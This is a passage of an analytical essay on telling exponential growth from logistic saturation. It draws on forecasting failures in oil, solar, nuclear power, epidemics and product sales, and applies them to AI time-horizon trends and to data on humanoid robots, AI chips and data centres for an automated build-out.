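| 6% | 6% | 0.54 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.64 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.69 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.65 |
| 57% (inflection) | 57% | 0.52 |

Between an eighth and two fifths of the ceiling, the growth rate stays within about 5 percentage points of its peak. With an error of 7 percentage points in each annual figure, an observer would see a roughly constant growth rate for 1.7 years. The rate peaks at a quarter of the ceiling, 1.3 years before the inflection, when damping is already reducing it by a quarter.

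A steady growth rate therefore doesn't prove that a process has no limits. It may mean that nothing is slowing growth, or that engineers are improving the machines about as fast as conditions get worse. The difference matters because the improvement needed to cancel damping keeps growing. To hold the growth rate steady, machines must become 17% better as the system goes from an eighth to a quarter of the ceiling, and another 50% better as it goes from a quarter to a half. At Forethought's learning rate, machines improve by 26% per doubling, which is more than enough for the first step but only about half of what the second requires.

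The early shift towards steel and machinery can hide damping in the same way, and so can longer running hours. If these gains ended just as the best sites ran out, growth would fall faster than either cause alone could explain, and forecasters would have seen no earlier sign of it in the output figures.

### What better data can and cannot repair

More accurate readings allow earlier detection. In the example without learning, the test has a 95% chance of success after six years if the error per reading is at most 5.7%. For the same chance of success, the error must be at most 2.8% after five years, 1.2% after four, and 0.4% after three. Each additional year of warning thus requires at least halving the error. With a one-year doubling time, even very good statistics would give only about three years' notice.

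More frequent readings help if their errors are independent. Four readings a year with errors of 5% are about as informative as one with an error of 2.5%, so quarterly figures would move reliable detection from about half a year before the inflection to a year and a half. Another year of warning would take at least 16 readings a year, and probably more. If all the readings come from the same survey and share its errors, publishing them more often adds almost no information. A constant percentage undercount cancels when one figure is divided by another, but an undercount that changes as the system spreads to new regions can look like a change in growth.

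Averaging also works badly when errors are occasionally enormous. Sandberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which an average of 30 readings with bell-curve errors is as stable as an average of 10¹¹ readings from a distribution with very heavy tails.

Some of the variation in growth is real rather than measurement error. Growth would be faster in a year when a large mine opened and slower in a year when a storm closed the ports. If such events change the growth rate by about 7 percentage points from year to year, the average over four years is still uncertain by about 3.5 points, whether the figures arrive yearly or hourly. More frequent readings would describe each event in more detail, but only more years of data can average the events out, and a system that doubles annually doesn't have many years before its inflection.

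No amount of output data can fix the structural problems. Even perfect hourly figures would not separate the cells' birth rate from their death rate in Liu and colleagues' example, or separate learning from damping when the two cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest changing conditions during the experiment, such as the nutrient supply, so that parameters that were interchangeable have different effects.

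Measuring a second quantity can help more than measuring the first one better. Karami and colleagues test this with an epidemic model in which people become infectious some time after they catch the disease. They estimate the rate at which infected people become infectious, using different sets of data from the same 30 units of time. With new cases alone, the upper end of the confidence interval is 24 times the lower end. Adding the number of people who are currently infectious reduces this ratio to about 4, and also adding the number who have recovered reduces it to about 3.

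## How past forecasts of exponential growth and saturation fared

In simulations, early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but a poor estimate of the ceiling. Real forecasters have often misjudged the ceiling too, usually by expecting growth to stop too soon. Others expected growth to continue when it was about to level off. A few judged the ceiling correctly, mostly by using information that the growth figures didn't contain.

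### Oil and the ceiling that moved

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast when U.S. oil production would peak. Because oil in the ground is finite, the total extracted so far has to follow some kind of S-curve, and yearly production peaks at its inflection. Hubbert took the ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil the country would ever produce, not from production figures, and drew production curves that used up that amount. The curve for 150 billion barrels peaked in about 1965, and the one for 200 billion in about 1970.

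American oil production did peak in 1970, 17% above Hubbert's higher curve, and had fallen by almost half by 2008. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock. Production passed the 1970 record of 9.6 million barrels a day in 2018 and now exceeds 13 million. The forecast was good for the deposits reachable with the methods of the time, and it held for decades.

Hubbert's world forecast was much less accurate. He expected production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and estimated that about 1,250 billion barrels would ever be extracted. The world has already extracted about 1,500 billion, and it produces more oil each year than it did in 2000. By 1956, American oilfields had been explored thoroughly enough for geologists to estimate their contents fairly well, but large parts of the world had not been well explored.

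Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production. They had decades of data and a good reason to expect a limit, but Sandberg and colleagues report that by 2021 these forecasts had failed fairly consistently. Sandberg and colleagues took their list of forecasts from Wikipedia's article on peak oil. The list leaves out people who saw no peak coming, so it can't show how oil forecasters did in general.

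### Solar power

Official solar projections were too low by a much larger factor. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected 244 GW for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 1,860 GW at the end of 2024, by the International Renewable Energy Agency's count. The IEA's projection implied a doubling every six years, while actual capacity doubled every 2.4 years. Greenpeace's 2009 forecast of 921 GW for 2030 was also too low.

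For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual solar capacity additions staying roughly level, while actual additions rose from under 20 GW in 2010 to about 600 GW in 2024. The agency presents these scenarios as the consequences of existing policies, not as predictions.

Much of the error came from underestimating how fast solar power would get cheaper. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade instead of the 23% implied by the average projection. Extending the experience curve would have come much closer. An experience curve contains no ceiling, though, so Way and colleagues had to assume when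 the growth of solar power would slow.

In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues looked for the slowdown directly by fitting S-curves to individual countries. In countries where growth had stopped accelerating, solar power's peak growth had typically been 0.6% of the national electricity supply per year. They thought the world as a whole might struggle to match the fastest countries. In 2024, according to the think tank Ember, global solar output rose by about 1.5% of the world's electricity supply, two and a half times the typical national peak.

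Solar power in Germany shows the weakness of S-curves fitted to a single country. Germany installed about 8 GW in 2012 and less than 2 GW in 2014, after the government cut subsidies. An S-curve fitted then would have placed the inflection around 2011 and looked right for years. But panels kept getting cheaper, and in 2023 Germany installed more than 14 GW.

The world total may now be going through something similar. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted additions of about 450 GW in 2023, 600 GW in 2024 and 650 GW in 2025. Analysts at BloombergNEF expected a slight fall in 2026, largely because China had changed how it pays solar producers. If additions have peaked, total capacity has passed an inflection point, though Germany's experience suggests it may not be the last.

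### Nuclear power, where the boom did stop

Around 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have a thousand reactors by 2000, but it had 104. The data had seemed to support the forecast. About forty reactors were running, utilities ordered about forty more in 1973, and electricity use had been doubling every decade. To reach a thousand, the number of reactors had to double only once every six years.

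Orders for nuclear reactors collapsed long before construction did. US utilities ordered four reactors in 1975 and none between 1979 and the late 2000s, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 on. World capacity kept rising for years because builders were finishing earlier orders. It grew from about 16 GW in 1970 to 135 GW in 1980 and 320 GW in 1990, but reached only 350 GW in 2000.

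After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in American electricity use fell from about 7% a year to less than 3%, so utilities no longer needed most of the nuclear plants they had planned. High interest rates made slow projects expensive, and construction times rose from about six years to more than ten, partly because regulators changed safety rules while plants were being built. Orders had already collapsed by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island made the situation worse. Uranium and sites remained plentiful, so the collapse was not due to a physical limit.

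France stopped building reactors for a different reason. Its state-owned utility kept building until around 1990, when nuclear power supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity and there was little other generation left to replace. A forecaster with only the capacity figures couldn't have told whether growth had stopped because the market was saturated or because buyers had withdrawn.

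### Epidemics and slowdowns that are not ceilings

Spain locked down on 14 March 2020, and within two weeks its growth in Covid-19 cases was visibly slowing. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to the active cases from 1 to 29 March to see whether the slowdown meant a peak was coming. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would end growth at all. Its 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth.

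Active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the 26% estimate wrong, since events with that probability happen about one time in four. The government also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the forecast and the outcome reflect different policies.

The model explains how growth can slow sharply without approaching a ceiling. Healthy people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because of essential jobs or because they break the rules. Let β be the rate at which each case infects others and m the rate at which cases recover or die. The growth rate of active cases then moves

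from β − m to βp/(p + q) − m

Castro and colleagues' middle estimates per day were β = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and m = 0.021. With these values, the growth rate falls from 0.404 to 0.022 per day, and the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to 31. This is a change to a slower exponential, although it looks like saturation on a graph, and the epidemic keeps growing until too few people are left to infect.

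When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from these values and fitted only the growing phase, 3% of the futures compatible with those data still showed the epidemic under control. Adding more data didn't always narrow the range. Even after the real peak, their estimates of when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases spanned about three months.

An industrial build-out could slow in the same way if, for example, governments began to require a year of environmental review before each new factory. The growth rate would fall over a few years and then settle at a lower constant value. Forecasters who fitted a logistic curve while the rate was falling would predict a ceiling that did not exist.

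Other epidemic forecasters reported much more certainty. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections. Confirmed cases passed that total that same July, and by September 2021 they were at least ten times as high as the forecast. Second waves and government failures explain part of the gap, but Sandberg and colleagues found that sigmoid forecasts tended to predict the end of outbreaks too early.

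### Product sales and ceilings that follow the data

Companies that launch a product want to know how many people will eventually buy it, and many use the Bass model to estimate this. If N people have bought the product so far and m is the ceiling, the number of new buyers per year is

(p + qN/m)(m − N)

Here p measures how readily people buy on their own, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. When p is zero, this is the logistic equation with q as the starting growth rate.

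By the 1990s, researchers had noticed that the estimated ceiling was often close to the latest count of buyers. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) studied this in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, using the sales histories of twelve innovations and adding later data step by step. When the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. At that rate, doubling the number of buyers raises the estimated ceiling by about 43%, even if the true market has not changed.

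The real market might have grown, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated sales from a Bass model with a fixed ceiling. The estimates still drifted by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing data, fitting the model could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the influence of earlier buyers by 30%. A forecaster would then expect sales to rise faster and stop sooner than they would.

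More flexible models that allow for population growth or different kinds of buyer made the drift larger when Van den Bulte and Lilien tried them on six innovations. The data contained too little information even for the simple model, so models with more parameters did worse.

### The 2026 dispute over AI capability

People are now having the same argument about AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR estimates it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

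METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for fitting an exponential rather than a logistic curve. Growth had shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason also weakens METR's case, because it means the early data can't rule out a nearby ceiling.

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted sigmoid curves to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A single sigmoid put the inflection on 6 June 2025, already in the past. They then multiplied two sigmoids, one for the base models and one for training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. This model put the inflection for base models on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June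 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

Ge and colleagues called this a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. They also acknowledged that comparing the fits was unfair. The plain sigmoid had by far the smallest error, but they measured error in task length, whereas METR had fitted its logarithm. On their measure, a ten-minute miss counts the same for a model with a two-hour horizon as for one with a two-minute horizon, so the latest few models largely determine the sigmoid.

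Their plain sigmoid was out of date almost immediately. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the fitted inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve has to level off below five hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, in December 2025, and Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, in February 2026.

Forecasters who expected growth to continue also underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Less than two months later she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)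 reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Forecast for late 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid of Ge and colleagues | Under 5 hours |
| Exponential at the 2019–2025 pace | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra's middle estimate | 24 hours |
| Cotra's range (20th to 80th percentile) | 15 to 40 hours |
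| METR's result in November 2026 | About 40 hours |

The two-part curve can't rise by much more than one doubling after June 2026, because by then reasoning is at half its ceiling and the base models are already levelling off. At METR's latest pace, that doubling would have been complete by about the end of September. The November results show no plateau on tasks that a computer can check, though five months is a short test.

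Part of the two-part hypothesis is well supported. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that several measures of capability sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, as expected if a separate technology had raised the curve. But Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a simpler case, in which all the sigmoids grow from the start. The growth rate of the sigmoids' product is then the sum of their individual growth rates, which can only fall. METR's doubling time has instead shortened, from seven months over the long run to 129 days since 2023 (as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*) and then to 3.6 months.

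Forecasts of AI capability have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours.

The November figure is uncertain. METR had warned that its earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and for Opus 4.6 the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. METR (2026) also calculated that other reasonable ways of fitting the success rates would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date of a given horizon by only about two months, so it has little effect on the trend.

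METR's choice of tasks matters much more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that the best model had still moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart of time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If these ratios stayed constant, the curve would be lower but its doubling time would be the same. But Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues,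 exponential growth on checkable tasks will be a poor guide to AI's progress on ordinary work.

The plateau that Ge and colleagues describe depends on breakthroughs becoming scarce, and AI may now be helping to produce them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

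A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not industrial output. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability e and fails if it makes a single mistake. It then completes half of all tasks that have about 0.69/e steps, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138. A steady percentage fall in errors is therefore enough to make time horizons grow exponentially. Industrial capacity has to be built, powered and replaced, and doubling the number of steelworks takes twice as much steel, land and power. Better AI could raise the growth rate of a build-out by improving designs and schedules, but a longer time horizon doesn't increase the amount of copper available to mine.

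### How large the errors were, and which forecasts did better

Measured in doublings, misses in very different fields can be compared directly.

| Quantity and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors in 2000 (about 1973) | 1,000 | 104 | 3.3 too high |
| AI time horizon in August 2025 (early 2025) | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
| All oil the world will ever extract (1956) | 1,250 billion barrels | 1,500 billion so far | At least 0.3 too low |
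| World solar capacity in 2030 (2009) | 244 GW | 1,860 GW by 2024 | At least 2.9 too low |
| Ceiling of the AI time horizon (February 2026) | Under 5 hours | About 40 hours so far | At least 3 too low |
| Total Covid-19 infections (July 2020) | 14 million | At least ten times as many | At least 3.3 too low |

We can't tell from these cases how often forecasts fail, because people remember the ones that failed badly. Van den Bulte and Lilien's results are a better guide to ordinary errors. An estimated ceiling 20% too low is off by only a third of a doubling, which is in the same direction as most of the famous failures but far smaller. But their data usually covered a large part of each product's sales history, which an observer early in a build-out wouldn't have.

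*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several forecasting rules on a larger sample, the cost histories of 62 technologies, using only the earlier data to predict later costs. Experience curves did best, closely followed by a steady exponential fall in cost. Simple extrapolation therefore has a respectable record on cases that were not chosen for their fame. The sample still favours technologies that survived, since few people keep decades of cost data on those that do not sell.

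Costs also depend less directly on demand than sales do. Reactor builders needed customers, so a forecaster who extended the growth in reactor numbers was implicitly forecasting electricity demand, interest rates and safety rules. Construction took ten years, so a reactor had to be ordered by about 1990 to run in 2000. Anyone who counted orders could have known by 1975 that something had gone wrong, 15 years before world capacity levelled off.

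Hubbert's American forecast also relied on geological estimates of how much oil could be recovered, which did not depend on the shape of the production curve. Raising the estimate by a third moved the predicted peak by only five years, so he could get the date roughly right even if the estimate was mediocre. His world forecast was wrong because the estimate covered ground that nobody had explored. The American forecast also failed eventually, because its estimate excluded oil that nobody could yet extract.

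Forecasts that assumed a single ceiling were least accurate when a new method could raise it, as fracturing did for oil and cheaper panels did for German solar power. The worst forecasts of continued growth were for industries whose buyers could change their minds. Forecasts of an AI-directed build-out could be wrong in either way, because its engineers would look for substitutes for every scarce input, and its owners or governments could cancel their orders at any time.

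## What data on robots, chips and data centres show so far

Statistics already exist for several of the machines that an AI-directed build-out would need. These statistics can't yet show whether the build-out would grow exponentially or logistically, because people still build most of the machines and the rest of the economy pays for them.

### The latest figures

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number had slightly more than doubled in seven years, and at 9% a year it would take eight years to double again. Annual installations have grown less steadily. The Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports that they reached about 553,000 in 2022 and were still 2% below that in 2024. They rose 11% in 2025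 to more than 600,000, although a forecaster with data only up to 2024 might have concluded that the market was saturated. All of the 2025 increase came from China, where installations grew by almost 60,000, while the total for the rest of the world stayed near 247,000.

Production of humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, is much smaller but is growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports the firm's newest figures of over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months.

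Other counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 30,000 (compared in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), a gap equal to about four months of growth at the current pace. The higher figure comes from a Chinese industry alliance and covers only Chinese makers. The market research firm IDC counts nearly 25,000, a 432% rise according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). That implies a doubling time of five months, compared with six from Counterpoint's figures.

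Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter by new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity followed a logistic curve, a slowdown of that size would mean capacity had reached about a quarter of its ceiling and would pass the inflection before the end of 2024. Instead, quarterly additions kept growing at about the lower rate. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

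These estimates have large errors. For one Nvidia chip in one quarter of 2022, Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 113,000 to 191,000 units. That is a typical error of about 16%, three times the 5% that already made a slowdown hard to detect in the earlier example. Adding up the estimates for many chips cancels some of the error, but only the part they don't share.

The measured growth rate also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but that figure can also rise because owners put more of their chips in one place.

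Data centres' electricity use grows far more slowly. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the world's energy use. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or growth of nearly 16% a year. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) cites a projection of 950 terawatt-hours, or growth of 14% a year. Computing capacity can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more per watt, and because data centres also run ordinary websites and software, whose electricity use grows more slowly.

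According to the agency, late grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding growth back. Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), adds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, notes that Singapore halted data centre approvals in 2019 and that Ireland's grid operator froze most new projects in 2022. The highest published forecast for 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest.

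| Series | Period | Increase per year | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 2024 to 2025 | 9% | 0.09 | 8 years |
| Humanoids shipped | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Nearly 300% | 1.4 | 6 months |
| AI computing capacity added per quarter | Since 2024 | 150% | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Data-centre electricity | 2025 to 2030 (projected) | 14–16% | 0.13–0.14 | 5 years |

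With today's production methods, full reinvestment and realistic delays, Binder's automated economy would grow at 0.45 to 0.95 per year. Shipments of humanoid robots are already growing faster than that, although humanoids do almost none of the work of making new ones.

### Growth by purchase and growth by reproduction

Suppose the rest of the economy buys P new machines a year for a system of N machines, and the system adds σ machines of its own for each one it has. Then

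dN/dt = P + σN

and the growth rate is P/N + σ. A system of 100 machines that can expand by 10% a year on its own will double if outsiders buy it another 90. If outsiders double their purchases every year, the system keeps doubling too. When they stop, growth falls to 10%. The record up to that day would look the same if σ were zero and outsiders had bought 100 machines in the first year instead of 90.

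Growth by purchase can be very fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), a report for Epoch AI, collects cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and that of synthetic rubber 4.65-fold, which are continuous annual growth rates of 1.0 and 1.5. The government redirected car plants and workers to the war effort, and the planes themselves did not add to the capacity to build more planes. Wartime production dropped sharply once the demand was gone.

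The AI build-out also depends on outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis which found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by about 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Investors can cover the gap for a while, as when Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

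If investors refused to lend more, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, and its growth rate would fall from 0.53 to 0.21. That slowdown would reflect investors' expectations about AI profits, not a limit on how fast automated factories could multiply.

Humanoid makers also depend on outsiders. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials that relied on government subsidies, strategic investments and supply-chain partnerships. Unitree, the second-largest maker, is profitable, so subsidies don't fully explain the growth in production. But more than 60% of humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research. Most of the increase in the third quarter then came from parks, shops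 and other public venues (Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026)), where robots don't help make more robots.

### A model of androids that make androids

Zaccone and colleagues separate the two kinds of growth in a model of the world's humanoid population. (Ausubel also helped devise the logistic curve with a moving ceiling.) They call manufacture that doesn't depend on existing robots "Direct" and growth that existing robots drive "Replicative". With a as the number of humanoids in billions, their baseline is

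da/dt = (q + ra) × exp(−1.89 × a^0.59)

The constant q adds about 10,500 robots a year, regardless of how many already exist. The term ra, with r at 0.65 per year, represents an industry that expands as robots become common, though people still run the factories. The exponential damping factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.15 at a billion robots.

Zaccone and colleagues chose these values so that the curve runs from 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050. For the years between, they used the timing of a Morgan Stanley forecast for the United States. Their equation fits this timing much better than an exponential or a logistic curve does, but the fit reflects only the shape of the forecast. They say that only actual yearly counts can test the equation.

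The first such counts agree with the baseline equation. For the end of September 2026, it gives 43,000 humanoids if the starting figure refers to mid-2025 and 65,000 if it refers to January of that year. Counterpoint's figures add up to about 54,000 for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. This comparison tests only growth by purchase, because the baseline includes no other kind of growth.

Zaccone and colleagues add a term, μa × exp(ka), to represent robots that help make robots. The yearly growth these robots contribute, net of retirements, is μ, and k is positive if each robot becomes more productive as the number of robots rises.

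| Assumption | Year in which humanoids outnumber people |
|---|---|
| Baseline only | Not by 2100 (4.0 billion humanoids, 10.2 billion people) |
| Robots make robots from 2050, μ = 0.04, k = −0.05 | About 2100 |
| The same with k = 0 | About 2090 |
| The same with k = 0.05 | About 2083 |
| Robots make robots from 2035, μ = 0.205, k = 0.10 | 2050 |

The last row is a stress test, for which they calculated the μ needed to reach equality in 2050. The other dates depend just as much on the choice of 0.04. No data support that value, and it is less than a tenth of Binder's lowest rate with full reinvestment and delays. If robots could instead double in number every year, a billion of them in 2050 would outnumber people by 2054.

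Robots can sustain their own numbers only if each one contributes, on average, to more than one new robot before it retires. With a service life of ten years and constant productivity, the threshold is 0.1 new robots per robot per year. For robots to outnumber people by 2100, the rate would have to be about 0.13. Both rates are low for machines that can do a worker's job, but a robot counts as made by robots only if robots also supplied its share of the steel, chips and electricity.

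### What the supply chain allows

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could rise if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, so their estimate describes growth driven by purchases. They put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids, doubling every six months, but warn that the trend starts from a tiny base and that few buyers yet want the robots for productive work.

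At that pace, makers would produce 64,000 humanoids in 2026. They produced 38,000 in the first nine months, so they would need 26,000 in the last quarter. If they only repeat the third quarter, the total will be about 54,000 and the doubling time about seven months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) projects 60,000. Comparing the third quarter with the average of the earlier quarters suggests a doubling time of eight months, though one quarter is too little to establish a slowdown. In Denain and Rivière's own scenario, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027.

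Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A simple humanoid needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. If reducer makers never expanded, humanoid production would reach that limit after three doublings from its third-quarter rate, in 18 months to two years. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to at least quadruple output by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

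More dexterous robots would reach the limit sooner. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the ceiling to about 170,000 robots a year, less than one and a half doublings away. Simple grippers are enough for carrying boxes, but assembling other robots may require better hands. As of July 2026, Tesla had not disclosed any verified production Optimus robots from its new line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), and Elon Musk said that "there is no existing supply chain" for the robot.

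Setting up a factory takes at least six to nine months in China, and two years or more in most Western countries unless a company converts an existing car plant. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000 shipments in 2030. Extending the six-month doubling time would give 16 million.

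### The closure share

To separate the two kinds of growth, someone would have to measure how much of the work machines do. Designers of self-replicating factories measure closure in parts, but for a real economy it is more practical to define a closure share by labour, as the part of the work on new robots, machines and power equipment that automated machines do, counting suppliers all the way back to the mine. Since people are easier to count than tasks, it can be written as

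C = 1 − h/h₀

where h is the number of human hours that now go into a given piece of equipment and h₀ is the number it would take without automation. Nobody can observe h₀ directly, so in practice it would be the figure for a base year such as 2025, and C would measure progress since then.

The closure share, C, depends on the whole production chain. If a robot takes 200 hours of human work and final assembly accounts for 20 of them, a company that fully automates assembly reaches a closure share of 10%. With a fixed workforce that can move between tasks, output can rise by a factor of 1/(1 − C) before labour runs short. That is a rise of only 11% at a closure share of 10%, but 3.3 doublings at 90% and 6.6 at 99%.

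Published figures cover only part of the labour needed to build a humanoid robot. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its factory in the United States, and build 10,000 humanoids a year. That is about 100 hours of labour per robot if each person works 2,000 hours a year. Denain and Rivière think 6,000 robots a year is more realistic, which would raise the figure to about 170 hours. Their staffing estimates for much larger plants imply 8 to 24 hours per robot. All these numbers are plans or extrapolations, and they exclude work done outside the factory.

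Counterpoint reports that 13% of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, fewer than 3,000, went to manufacturing. This gives a rough upper bound on how many humanoids could be helping to make machines. Some work on lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and the Chinese maker Galbot has tested its robots at CATL, which produces batteries that a build-out would need. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure AI plan production lines where robots would do some of the work, but it doesn't give their share.

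The 5 million industrial robots probably contribute far more, since some of them already weld and machine parts for capital goods. But a count of robots doesn't measure how many hours people still work alongside them, and no regular data series gives those hours for reducers, machine tools, transformers or the metals in them. Analysts could estimate the hours by combining employment statistics with input-output tables, but the survey behind the full American tables takes place only every five years, in which time a system that doubled annually would grow 32-fold.

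## What to measure before the curve bends

Counting the human hours behind each machine would show how much work people still do, but not whether growth is about to slow. For that, an observer has to look for damping, which often begins as a higher cost of adding the next mine, power line or factory. These costs can rise for several doublings before they make up enough of the total to slow output.

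### Growth rate against size

The simplest check is to plot each year's growth rate against the size of the system. Exponential growth gives a level line, and logistic growth gives a straight line that slopes down to zero at the ceiling. If costs rise by a fixed percentage with every doubling, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. The plot needs only a yearly physical count. It uses the same output figures as the statistical tests described earlier, so it gives no earlier warning than they do. However, its shape suggests what kind of damping is at work.

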